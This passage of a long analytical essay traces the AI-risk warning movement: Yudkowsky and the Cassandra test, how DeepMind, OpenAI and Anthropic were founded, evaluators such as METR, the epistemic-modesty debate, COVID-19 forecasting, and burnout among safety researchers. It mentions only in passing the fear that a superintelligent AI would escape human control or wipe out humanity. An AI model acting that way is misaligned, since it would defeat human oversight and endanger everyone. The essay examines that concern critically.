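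Yudkowsky does much worse on expertise and data. Eddy told Altucher, in *Secrets in Life*, that everyone in the book who had been right was a proven technical expert on their topic. Yudkowsky had no degree, and reviewers had just compared his institute's research to the work of an unsupervised student. A defender could borrow Karnofsky's conclusion that the subject had no established experts, but that would make the test unusable. Clarke's Cassandras also asked their critics to find the mistake in their data. In 2017 nobody had data on superintelligent machines, so Yudkowsky could only ask critics to find the mistake in his argument. Clarke wanted people who saw a specific thing coming, but Yudkowsky said nobody knew whether superintelligence was five, forty or sixty years away.

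The other factors mostly fit. An AI that wipes out humanity would be unprecedented, and Clarke and Eddy think people wrongly dismiss a danger because it has never happened before. Nobody in particular was responsible for preventing it. Yudkowsky also objected to a wait-and-see approach, which Clarke and Eddy regard as a typical half-measure. But these factors explain why people might ignore a warning whether the catastrophe is real or invented.

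In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who picks stocks for a living, tried the method on Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the book's own examples, in which the authorities had ignored a correct warning. The method seemed to give that warning fairly low priority. The blogger also tried it on several other warnings, including the joke about the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, which is water, and the answer each time was "maybe".

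However, Clarke and Eddy derived their factors from warnings that came true. Suppose officials ignore 1,000 warnings and only 10 are right. A checklist that picks out 9 of those 10, but also 20 percent of the 990 false ones, produces 207 apparent Cassandras, of whom about 4 percent are real. The book discusses a few failed warnings, such as the prediction that overpopulation would cause growing famines from the 1970s, but a much larger sample of failures would be needed to find out how often false prophets are also anxious, abrasive and sure of their duty.

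By 2017 people had started to believe Yudkowsky, which also made him less of a Cassandra. Clarke and Eddy list Hawking, Gates, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos as sharing his concern about superintelligence. The blogger thought their AI chapter described Yudkowsky's worries fairly well but got expert opinion wrong. Clarke and Eddy write that nearly every expert expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years. The blogger put the share at less than half.

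Clarke and Eddy wanted the White House to set up an office to look for neglected warnings. The office would need some way to choose among them, and Clarke and Eddy's factors are more useful for explaining why a warning went unheard than for judging whether it is true.

### The founders who listened

Some of the people who later ran AI laboratories had been listening to Yudkowsky for years. Shane Legg was commenting on his essays before he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, Thiel, who had also given money to the Singularity Institute. According to Business Insider, Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting and won Thiel over by talking about chess, and Thiel went on to invest about $2.25 million. Yudkowsky may have helped the founders reach Thiel,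 but this account doesn't suggest that Thiel invested because of a warning about AI. Tallinn's investment fund joined in later rounds.

Karnofsky was right to suspect in 2012 that Thiel's money did not mean he agreed with the warners. Gizmodo reported on recordings of a private lecture in which Thiel described the modern Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg, the climate campaigner] or Eliezer".

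Sam Altman started much closer to Yudkowsky's position. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. So he accepted the warners' claim about how powerful AI could become, and much of their claim about the danger, and at the end of that year he helped found OpenAI to build it.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was less than two years old. The grant was 60 times the foundation's first to MIRI. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety work, so the foundation was paying for influence over a laboratory rather than rewarding early warning. The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were also its technical advisers and shared a house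 with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties show how few people were assessing one another's work, though not that the grant was a mistake.

Amodei and Chris Olah, two of the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers, later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among its first investors. Anthropic's founders therefore knew the early warners' work well, and at least some had examined it closely. The advisers as a group had doubted that MIRI's mathematics would make AI safe. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers also suspected that safety research would go best alongside the most advanced AI systems, which is a reason to work at a laboratory or start one.

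### Did the warnings start the race?

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". In the full post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman says that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *Book Review* similarly calls the warnings intoxicating as well as alarming. Some readers who are told for years that a machine could remake the world will want to build it.

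Yudkowsky has not welcomed the credit, and has written that the launch of OpenAI wrecked humanity's chances of survival. By that standard, the early warnings, even if all true, may have done more harm than good.

Altman's "more than anyone else" is hard to believe. He knows better than most people why OpenAI began, but he was also teasing a critic of his company. University researchers made the breakthroughs in deep learning around 2012 without Yudkowsky's help, and large technology companies soon began hiring them. Someone would probably have tried to build very powerful AI anyway. The warnings may have brought the attempt forward, though nobody can say by how much.

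Defenders of the warners reply that if the technology was coming anyway, it is better for people who take the danger seriously to lead its development than for companies that never thought about it. This argument has some merit, since the founders who had read the warnings did hire safety researchers. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft's money, so both laboratories ended up tied to the kind of company they were supposed to improve on. Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board also gave it little lasting control. Karnofsky had left the board before it dismissed Altman in 2023 and then had to reinstate him.

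If the warnings did speed up AI, they could still be true, but there would be reason to distrust the warners' judgment about how powerful people respond to warnings. That judgment is a different skill from foreseeing what a technology can do. Some of the warners had worried from the start that publicity would set off a race, so they can't all have been naive about it.

### Evaluators with contracts

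By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were also giving outsiders a more formal role, through agreements that gave METR and other independent evaluators access inside the companies. This is close to what Weber meant by routinisation. METR began inside a nonprofit that Christiano founded, which links it directly to the small circle that was arguing about MIRI's papers in 2016. But an evaluator doesn't need to have been worried in 2001 or to have endured ridicule. Its access comes from a contract, and other researchers can criticise its tests. A 25-year-old who joins METR has this authority from the first day and loses it on leaving. Evaluators who publish their methods and results also answer one of Karnofsky's complaints from 2012, because they let other people catch their mistakes.

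These evaluators are still less independent than bank examiners. A bank examiner works for the state, and the bank can't choose a different examiner or end the arrangement. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. If its findings hurt Anthropic's business, the company could decline to renew the agreement, and METR would lose its access however good its methods were.

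## The case for trusting your own judgment against the experts, from 2017

Karnofsky took about three years to decide that AI researchers had no strong hidden answer to the early warnings. In November 2017 Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book about when an outsider can reach that kind of conclusion without waiting for the experts to agree. He was arguing partly with friends who favoured epistemic modesty and thought people should worry more about deluding themselves.

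### Errors that nobody gains by correcting

The book begins with a case where outsiders should assume they are wrong. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky imagines a $20 bill that has stayed on the floor of New York's Grand Central Station for hours. Anyone who thinks they see one should suspect a fake, because one of the thousands of people walking past would have picked up a real one. The same goes for large companies' share prices. Someone who notices that a share is too cheap can get rich by buying it, which pushes up the price until the error is gone. Yudkowsky writes that neither he nor the reader can predict a 5 percent move in Microsoft's share price over two months.

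This only works because correcting the mistake pays and anybody is free to do it. Elsewhere a mistake can last for decades even if many clever people have noticed it. In a review of the book, Scott Alexander lists Yudkowsky's three causes. The decision-maker may gain nothing by getting it right. The people who know the answer may be unable to convince those who need it, much as an honest seller can't prove that a used car is sound. Or the system may be broken in several places, so that nobody can improve it alone. For example, a researcher who wants to work on an unfashionable problem needs a willing funder, and such a funder needs a willing researcher.

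Yudkowsky had AI in mind. Before 2015 hardly any academics worked on making advanced AI safe, and someone who deferred to experts might have concluded that there was nothing useful to do. But if academics need citations and grant-makers want prestige, both will ignore a vital problem that offers neither. Their neglect is therefore only weak evidence that the problem is unimportant. Since it isn't evidence of importance either, Yudkowsky still had to show that the problem matters by arguing about AI itself.

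This argument doesn't depend on the experts being fools. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky recalls his surprise at meeting someone who thought he blamed slow scientific progress on stupid scientists. He also warns against lazy cynicism. For years, American hospitals gave babies with certain digestive disorders an intravenous food with the wrong fats in it, and many died. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy a better product from a hospital in Boston, which counts against the cynical explanation that parents don't really care about their babies.

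The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, praised the book but thought it neglected plain stubbornness. He wrote that about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies had ended at one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off but chose not to.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example began with a footnote in which he called Japan's monetary policy deranged because the central bank was creating too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know that. John had good reason to ask, because he had seen Yudkowsky endorse a theory of obesity that turned out badly wrong. John later won money from Yudkowsky by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

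Yudkowsky's answer was that the bank's governors would not receive a bonus if the Japanese economy grew by a trillion dollars. No outsider could correct their mistake, since only the bank controlled the money supply. Nor could anyone profit from knowing about it, because investors had already marked down Japanese shares. Alexander illustrates the governors' position with invented scores for what each outcome would do to their reputation:

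| Policy | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Tight money (the respectable choice) | +10 | 0 |
| Loose money (the disreputable choice) | +10 | −10 |

Suppose the economy has a 30 percent chance of booming under tight money and a 60 percent chance under loose money. A governor can expect a score of 0.3 × 10 = 3 from tight money, but only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from loose money. So a governor who understands the economics perfectly but cares only about reputation will choose tight money, even though it is half as likely to work.

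Yudkowsky read economists who disagreed with the bank and decided that one of them, the blogger Scott Sumner, had the better argument. He did not design a better policy of his own. Ben Bernanke and other eminent economists had also criticised the bank. In 2013 the bank changed course under a new governor and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3 percent in real terms.

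He admits that he cherry-picked the example, but a later LessWrong post, *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, argues that he also got it wrong and that this undermines a key point in the book. Between 2013 and 2017 Japan's economy grew by only about 1 percent a year after inflation. Some of his defenders replied that the bank never loosened its policy enough to test his advice. If so, he may still have been right about the bank, but the events he cited didn't confirm it. By then other people had already repeated the success story in their accounts of the book. Alexander's review says that the Japanese economy "instantly improved".

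### A licence to be a hero

In *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue he released as a supplement to the book, Yudkowsky (2017) applied the theory to his own career. He wrote most of it in 2014, when his Harry Potter novel was already famous, but set it in a California park in 2010, when his younger self has just started the novel. Pat Modesto, who knows fan fiction well, asks him why he thinks it will be any good. They are joined by a masked stranger who is obviously Yudkowsky from 2014.

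The stranger describes what the novel will achieve, including more reviews than any of the other 500,000 or so Harry Potter stories on its website. The younger Yudkowsky gives a success of that size a 10 percent chance, while Pat thinks 0.1 percent would be generous. Pat then breaks the project into steps, estimating an 80 percent chance that Yudkowsky will stay enthusiastic, 50 percent that he'll write fast enough, 25 percent that he can get the story in his head onto the page, and 50 percent that he'll learn quickly enough from his mistakes. Multiplied together, these come to 5 percent, and Pat hasn't yet considered whether readers will like the story.

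Yudkowsky replies that the steps aren't independent, since an enthusiastic writer will probably also write faster, and that someone who fails at one step can often recover. Listing enough things that must go right can make any project look hopeless. This is a good objection to Pat's method, though it doesn't show that 10 percent was right.

Pat also asks Yudkowsky what fan fiction he has written before, which leading authors he has consulted and which of the field's awards he can name. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", meaning that Pat won't accept his ambition unless he already has the standing that success would give him. The stranger says most people instinctively feel that you need a certain status before you may reach for a higher one, and that they slap down anyone who reaches too far and then look for reasons.

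A second critic, Maude Stevens, does the same with AI. Pat finds it plausible that Yudkowsky could contribute to AI safety, because so few people work on it, but Maude finds the idea absurd. She first claims that other researchers already cover the subject. When that fails, she decides that grant-makers must have studied and rejected it, and then that they must be planning to fund it later. The younger Yudkowsky concludes that she needs to believe the authorities are competent, because otherwise someone unimportant could have noticed a problem they had missed.

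Yudkowsky uses the prophet narrative as evidence. He says people ridicule a claim because it is too grand for the person making it, whether or not it is mistaken. Pat's scorn about the novel would have been misplaced, so readers have less reason to take Maude's scorn about AI seriously.

But Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the conversation, and he already knew how the novel had turned out. He concedes in the dialogue that in 2010 he wouldn't have thought about his chances in those terms, so he reconstructed the 10 percent figure afterward. He had no comparable result to report from his work on AI. Even if he is right about status, the argument only removes a reason to doubt one's own judgment.

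Alexander doubted that ridicule has so little to do with error. If a man who has never taken a mathematics class says he has solved one of the field's most famous problems, people will dismiss him, and they will nearly always be right. Alexander thought people who ridicule a claim are probably applying a rule that usually works, and occasionally misapplying it. If so, ridicule is some evidence of error, and someone who is often ridiculed should worry at least a little.

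### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis made the fullest argument for the other side in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Lewis, who was researching catastrophic biological risks, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October, a day after Yudkowsky's first chapter appeared there. He argued that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other person equally well placed to judge.

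Lewis asks the reader to imagine Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After a long discussion, Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them, so the onlooker's best estimate is 60 percent. If the two disagree about thousands of trees, splitting the difference will produce smaller errors on average than always siding with Adam. Adam should therefore say 60 percent as well, because his opinion isn't more accurate just for being his own. If he moves back towards 80 percent because the leaves look convincing, he counts them twice, since he already based his first estimate on them.

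The advantage grows with the number of people. If 100 people make independent guesses of similar quality, their average is typically off by a tenth as much as a single guess. And most disagreements with experts aren't between equals. Lewis compares the layperson's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, and averaging the two readings wouldn't improve on the atomic clock's.

Lewis accepts that experts can be biased and have bad incentives, but he asks the person who points this out, "How are you better?" An amateur economist may have the same political bias as the professionals and know less economics. Drug companies want favourable results, but those are easier to get with a drug that works, so even a distorted system may do better than a clever person reading at home. Lewis also says that most crackpots have a "persecution narrative" to explain why the mainstream doesn't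 understand them. Someone who uses the prophet narrative to explain why experts disagree with them is therefore giving the same kind of explanation as crackpots do.

Lewis replies that deferring to experts does badly when a maverick is right and well when the maverick is wrong, which happens more often. He compares the best contrarians to venture capitalists. Their bold guesses come true more often than chance would predict, but most still fail. Lewis thinks that when such a person attacks a consensus, others should become less confident in it and look into the question, but shouldn't switch sides.

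If everybody deferred, nobody would discover anything. Lewis's solution to this problem is to keep two estimates, one based on your own reading of the evidence and one that takes other people's views into account. You can then spend years developing an unpopular theory while accepting that it is probably wrong. His example is Scott Sumner, the economist whom Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan. Sumner wrote that he should argue for his own view, but that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy.

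Lewis's position has weaknesses, several of which he lists himself. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept a rule as strong as his, so by that rule he should probably abandon it. To keep it, he has to exempt it from itself. It can also be hard to identify the experts. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project knew that one could be built. The same difficulty arises in AI, where a person could defer to the thousands who built AI systems or to the handful who had studied what might go wrong with very powerful ones.

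He thought the rationalist and effective altruist communities were too confident in dealing with outsiders and too deferential among themselves, where agreement with a few "thought leaders" came close to "fawning obeisance". If he is right, many members have adopted somebody else's judgment while believing they are trusting their own.

Alexander agreed with Lewis that people often do well to take the outside view, which means asking how others in their position have fared. Alexander's father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share, and the family would remind him that everyone who bought one regretted it. Yudkowsky had written that he would take modesty seriously if its advocates started to outperform him. Alexander thought this missed the point, because modesty mainly helps people avoid disasters such as buying a time-share, and nobody becomes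 famous for that.

Yudkowsky's other defence was that people who read his book are likely to reason better than average and so lose more by deferring. Alexander accepted that this was probably true, but compared the book to a guide that tells everyone to buy lots of shares and carries a label saying to deliver it only to Warren Buffett. The advice may be right for Buffett, but other people can read the label and decide it means them. Bayesian Investor, who also reviewed the book, thought Yudkowsky had some legitimate complaints about the outside view but went "a bit overboard".

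### Telling good contrarians from cranks

In the dialogue, Pat points out that cranks with bad theories of physics also say they have reasons they can't explain. The younger Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know what goes on in their minds, and doubts that telling them to be modest would help. He would rather that someone who disagrees with economists read a textbook. The book itself offers more practical tests.

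The central test in *Inadequate Equilibria* is to ask who would gain by correcting the supposed error. This rules out stock tips, because traders would profit from correcting a wrong price, but a crank can pass the test easily, since almost every institution has some bad incentives. Yudkowsky concedes that some readers will always find a bad incentive and conclude that they can beat the field.

A stricter test requires people to pick a side in an existing dispute between experts instead of inventing a theory. Yudkowsky compares this to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it. Someone who invents a new physics alone fails the test. But the test relies on choosing the right experts, and Yudkowsky accepts that many people end up choosing faith healers.

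He also advises people to watch whose short-term predictions come true and to check their own results. The treatment for winter depression that he was building for his partner grew to 130 bulbs and cost about $600. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent more time under fewer lights. He did not need to settle whether he knew more than her doctors, because the bulbs were cheap and he and his partner could both see what happened. He has also found by checking that he was wrong, as when he feared that a girlfriend was having a stroke and she was having her first migraine.

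Finally, Yudkowsky estimates how often a reader should expect to succeed. In a passage Robin Hanson quotes in *Why Be Contrarian?*, he says a person might substantially improve on what civilisation knows perhaps twice in a lifetime at most, combine other people's correct but unpopular ideas for their own use about once a year, and often choose successfully between experts. This test rules out someone who thinks they overturn a science every few months, but not a crank with only one big idea.

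These tests work best for small questions with quick answers. Yudkowsky's claim about AI was of the rarest kind, and in 2017 no experiment could check whether a machine far more intelligent than people would escape human control. Hanson, whom *Is my view contrarian?* also quotes, thinks honest contrarians should admit that views like theirs are less accurate on average and point to outside signs that they are an exception. Lewis relays a test that could provide such a sign, in which a contrarian and a sceptic pay an expert to read the argument and bet on whether it will change the expert's mind. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's papers was a rough version of this test, and it mostly went against MIRI. Stuart Russell's support for the broader warning is better evidence, since he was an established expert and the argument persuaded him.

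In the same chapter, Yudkowsky describes being asked in Europe why MIRI thought it could do better than academia. He answered that individual donors paid for its work, so its researchers didn't have to compete for publications. His listeners seemed to hear only a claim that MIRI was better than they were. His answer explains how MIRI could work on a neglected problem. But universities also provide critics, and an institute without the pressure to publish may receive less criticism.

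### The first months of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the community's judgment within weeks in early 2020, and the result became the first widely cited confirmation that it could see what the authorities had missed. By late January, people on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum were discussing how bad the new virus from Wuhan might get. On 27 February the rationalist blogger Jacob Falkovich published "Seeing the Smoke", named after an experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. Most people report the smoke when they are alone, but few do when others in the room ignore it. Falkovich thought people were likewise waiting for someone else to take the virus seriously, and he urged his readers to prepare.

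Many officials were still offering reassurance. The head of the World Health Organization said on 24 February that the outbreak was not yet a pandemic, and the organisation didn't call it one until 11 March. On 29 February Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said Americans did not yet need to change their daily habits. The same day the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public to stop buying masks, which he said would not protect them. Five weeks later the government was recommending cloth masks.

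Other experts had warned about the virus before Falkovich. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, said in mid-February that 40 to 70 percent of the world's adults might catch it within a year. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told Americans to expect it to spread in their communities and warned that the disruption might be severe. The rationalists who prepared early had therefore mostly picked the right side in a dispute between experts, as Yudkowsky recommends. This helped them and their readers, but it is a smaller achievement than recognizing a danger that every expert had missed.

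His theory of incentives partly explains why officials delayed. An official who shuts schools for an epidemic that never arrives will look foolish, while one who wrongly waits along with everyone else will not be the only one who was wrong. But officials also wanted to save scarce masks for hospital staff, which is a reason to discourage the public from buying them even if masks work.

Professional forecasters did badly as well. On 20 February a panel with strong records at the company Good Judgment gave only a 3 percent chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. In an essay that April, Alexander argued that the worst failure was less in predicting the pandemic than in treating the lack of proof as a reason for calm, as journalists and officials had done, when even a 10 percent chance was a good reason to prepare. A reader who deferred to the experts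 on the odds could still have followed this advice.

The most striking success contradicted Yudkowsky's book, which used share prices as its chief example of something outsiders can't beat. Wei Dai reported on LessWrong that he had bought options that would pay out if American share prices fell. Prices dropped by about a third between 19 February and 23 March, and he made a large profit. He may have found a real exception, but one trade isn't enough to rule out luck.

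People soon cited the episode in support of wider claims. In March 2020, Aaronson defended "armchair epidemiology" on his blog because alarmed amateurs had recently been a better guide than the official agencies. In May, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that governments had mishandled the virus despite previous epidemics, clear warning signs and broad agreement among experts, and so might mishandle AI even if it advanced slowly. The pandemic is good evidence for her point about governments, but much weaker evidence that the community was right about AI, because epidemiologists already understood how viruses spread and nobody had comparable knowledge of superintelligent machines.

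The community also made some COVID claims that proved wrong. In late February a LessWrong thread of practical advice recommended putting copper tape on frequently touched surfaces, but the virus turned out to spread mainly through the air. In December 2020 Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly pandemic reports were popular with rationalists, expected a more contagious variant to cause a huge wave across the United States in the spring. Cases rose modestly in April and then fell.

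In early 2021 John Wentworth, who later wrote about heroic responsibility, posted that he had made a nasal COVID-19 vaccine at home from a published recipe. Yudkowsky's book encourages cheap experiments of this kind. A few weeks later Wentworth reported that a commercial blood test had found no antibodies to the virus's spike protein in him or his girlfriend, though the test could have missed an immune response confined to the nose.

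## Burnout, despair and the costs of heroic responsibility, from 2021

Someone who distrusts the experts' calm and accepts Harry's rule that "it's always your fault" has little reason to stop working. Many people in AI safety say the work has worn them down, and some blame heroic responsibility. Several surveys have looked at how common such problems are, but none measured how responsible people feel for the whole outcome, so they can't show how the ideal affects people.

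### Surveys of effective altruists and AI safety workers

The most representative figures come from the general survey of effective altruists in 2022. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, a post from the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, reports that most respondents said their involvement had improved their mental health or made no difference. An analyst at Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between highly engaged people and the rest, or between those focused on the long-term future and those focused on present problems. If believing in a coming catastrophe harmed most believers, the long-term group should have reported worse effects. But respondents were assessing themselves, and the survey probably missed people who had left after bad experiences. The post adds that growing concern about existential risk may have changed the effects since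 then.

Mental health surveys had more trouble finding typical respondents. Danica Willbanks ran the first in 2018 and reached 303 people, but *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* warned readers not to take its estimates at face value. Respondents had more mental disorders than expected, but the data could not show whether the movement attracted people with disorders or only the survey did. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* drew on 352 responses and deliberately focused on people who were struggling.

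Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas (2023) report in *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* that their roughly 187 respondents rated their satisfaction with life at 6.6 out of 10, compared with an average of 7.3 in the European Union in 2018. However, the researchers had advertised the survey heavily in circles interested in mental health, and they warned against using the results to estimate how common problems are in the movement.

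The survey closest to AI safety dates from 2026. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, discussed it on an 80,000 Hours podcast. His team questioned people working on existential risk, animal welfare and building the effective altruism movement, and 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45. Few appeared to have an anxiety disorder or major depression, but 68 percent had trouble switching off from work, 59 percent reported some burnout and 56 percent felt guilt. The typical respondent picked six problems from a list. Forty-five percent had considered cutting back or leaving.

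With about 80 answers, a figure of 59 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 points even in a random sample, and people with problems may have been more willing to reply. Greenberg's results also combine AI safety with other causes and have no comparison group. They are good evidence that many people doing this work find it a strain, but not that it is more of a strain than other demanding jobs.

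People who have watched the field closely describe something similar. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* draws on a summer spent in 2026 at Constellation, an office shared by many of the main safety organisations, and reports "a fair amount of burnout" there. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist describes problems among clients in the field that go well beyond fear of doom. Because therapists mostly meet people who want help, this account is better evidence that such problems exist than of how common they are.

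### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

The most detailed testimony comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher who turned down Google for a lower-paid job at MIRI in 2015 and left in 2017. Her *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) responded to Zoe Curzi's account of her trauma after working at Leverage Research, another Bay Area group with a plan to save the world. Taylor wrote that most of what people found alarming about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

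She remembered noticing more and more ways other people weren't up to solving the alignment problem. She had special skills, so she came to feel that it was "uniquely my job to solve the problem". Colleagues told one another that MIRI was "actually trying" and others weren't. Several said humanity would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky.

In 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, and the institute became secretive. It told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. Researchers who wanted a collaborator had to speak to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. People also discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post on when advanced AI might arrive, arguing that open discussion could make it arrive sooner.

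She had a psychotic break that October, involving psychedelic drugs she had taken to try to fix several mental problems at once. She believed she had destroyed parts of the world, and she stayed still for days because she was afraid that moving would hurt the people near her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and then had months of severe depression. In her post she asked whether this was surprising after more than a year among people who encouraged her to think that a blog post could destroy the world. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals.

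Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he felt misunderstood in places. She had described him as saying that "we" must carry out a particular plan involving nanotechnology. He said that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and that the plan was only his best concrete idea at the time. Another commenter complained that Taylor should have clearly said that Leverage was substantially worse.

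Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, disputed her explanation. He attributed the breakdowns mainly to a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, and thought Vassar's criticisms of mainstream institutions had made people paranoid. Vassar denied this. After talking with him, Alexander updated his comment to say that the cases did come from one part of the rationalists' social network, but that Vassar might not have been a central member of it. One person who had a breakdown in 2017 said Vassar had nothing to do with causing it.

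In a follow-up post, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor suggested that her job was a further cause, because it had required her to think seriously about unlikely but terrible possibilities, including one in which somebody makes an AI torture enormous numbers of people. She regarded her delusion that she was creating hell as "a natural extension of this line of thought".

Taylor's story includes a crushing sense of duty, but also secrecy, frightening ideas, drugs and lost sleep, and their effects can't be separated using one person's history. She did not think MIRI was uniquely harmful, since ordinary companies and universities damage people too, and she did not regret choosing it over Google.

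### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He argued that humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a plausible plan. He said people should therefore stop aiming at survival and try to help humanity die with more dignity by improving its chances, even slightly.

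Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Raising humanity's chance from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 roughly doubles the odds, even though a gain of a tenth of a percentage point may feel pointless to the researcher responsible. The work therefore earns about as much dignity as raising the chance from 50 percent to 67 percent.

One reader wrote that the post had "literally brought me to tears" and asked how to cope with the idea that humanity is doomed. Others weren't sure whether Yudkowsky was serious, because he had published it on April Fools' Day. A comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved explained that the only jokes were the title and the answer to the last question, which falsely presented the rest of the post as a joke.

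*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explained how such a bleak message might help. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, and may stay in bed all day or spend their salaries on short-term pleasures. Few people can simply change that part of their psychology, but they may keep working if they have a goal they can reach. A supporter compared this to soldiers facing awful odds, who resolve to fight to the last breath rather than persuade themselves that a miracle is coming.

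*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* called the slogan "demotivating and depressing" and proposed one from card games. A losing player who plays to their outs assumes that the card they need will come, and prepares to use it. Under both slogans, people should do whatever most improves the odds, so the disagreement is about which slogan keeps people motivated, and that probably varies from person to person.

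The supporter also said that anyone who found the mindset harmful would not use it. That is too optimistic, because the reader who cried had read an expert they trusted say that everyone would probably die, and had not adopted a mindset. Nobody surveyed readers before and after the post, so how many it distressed and how many it kept at work are unknown.

### How the ideal might cause harm

Heroic responsibility has no natural stopping point. In a LessWrong discussion of Taylor's experience, one commenter described how it might turn into a belief in your own guilt. You start by treating a problem as yours to influence. Under Harry's rule, you can't then excuse yourself by saying you could have done nothing about it. If you could always have done something, every disaster happened partly because you failed to prevent it, and so is partly your fault.

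Another commenter answered, as a reader of the novel had in 2012, that taking on a problem doesn't mean you caused it. Someone on the commenter's team had volunteered to protect the team's property in Berkeley from heavy rain. But that volunteer could see when the job was done, and the distinction between taking on a problem and causing it is harder to keep in mind when the problem is the end of the world.

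Rest can then look like neglect. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, said it felt true to her that someone who isn't doing more should feel guilty. She also noticed that part of her wanted others to admire how hard she worked. Greenberg thought people in a community that values doing good can end up competing over "who can grind themselves the hardest". This can happen even if nobody wants it to, because each person sees the others' long hours but not their doubts.

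Secrecy can make a burden harder to bear by cutting people off from those who might help. A researcher who can't discuss a project with colleagues can't learn from them that someone else is handling part of the problem, or that a fear is exaggerated. Taylor had also grown distant from old friends and family, who did not understand why her work mattered so much. In Greenberg's survey, 32 percent of respondents reported loneliness or isolation, but the survey had no question about whether secrecy was the reason.

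People can also use an emergency to excuse bad management. Anna Salamon, who used to run CFAR, said she had sometimes heard people argue that AI risk was too urgent for managers to spend time fixing poor working conditions. She also suspected, though she found this harder to verify, that some people half-deliberately worked themselves hard on the promise of a supportive community without checking whether it existed.

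The ideal can also lead people to attempt too much. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined 100 people who each solve 1 percent of a problem and together solve all of it. If each instead tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01 percent, together they solve 1 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real mistake, since a large problem usually needs people who will do a limited job well.

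Overreach can do an individual serious harm. One person described leaving a career working with children for one in effective altruism. They became unhappy and unproductive, but stayed because many people around them were suffering and still working. When they finally tried to go back, they could no longer do their old job as well, and the family support they had counted on was no longer available.

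### Ordinary jobs and frightening beliefs

All these mechanisms are plausible, but so are simpler explanations. After Greenberg's results came out, a commenter set them beside figures for early-career academics that a chatbot had found in earlier studies:

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42%, if frequent |
| Anxiety | 54%, including ordinary worry | 39%, symptoms of a disorder |
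| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 27%, symptoms of a disorder |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24%, if severe (during the pandemic) |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51%, because of mental health |

The studies asked different questions, so small differences between their results mean little. The commenter mainly argued that AI safety may have reproduced a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. The commenter added that people in the field have a reason to blame their suffering on the exceptional importance of their work instead, because that explanation is flattering. The prophet narrative encourages this explanation by presenting hardship as part of seeing what others can't.

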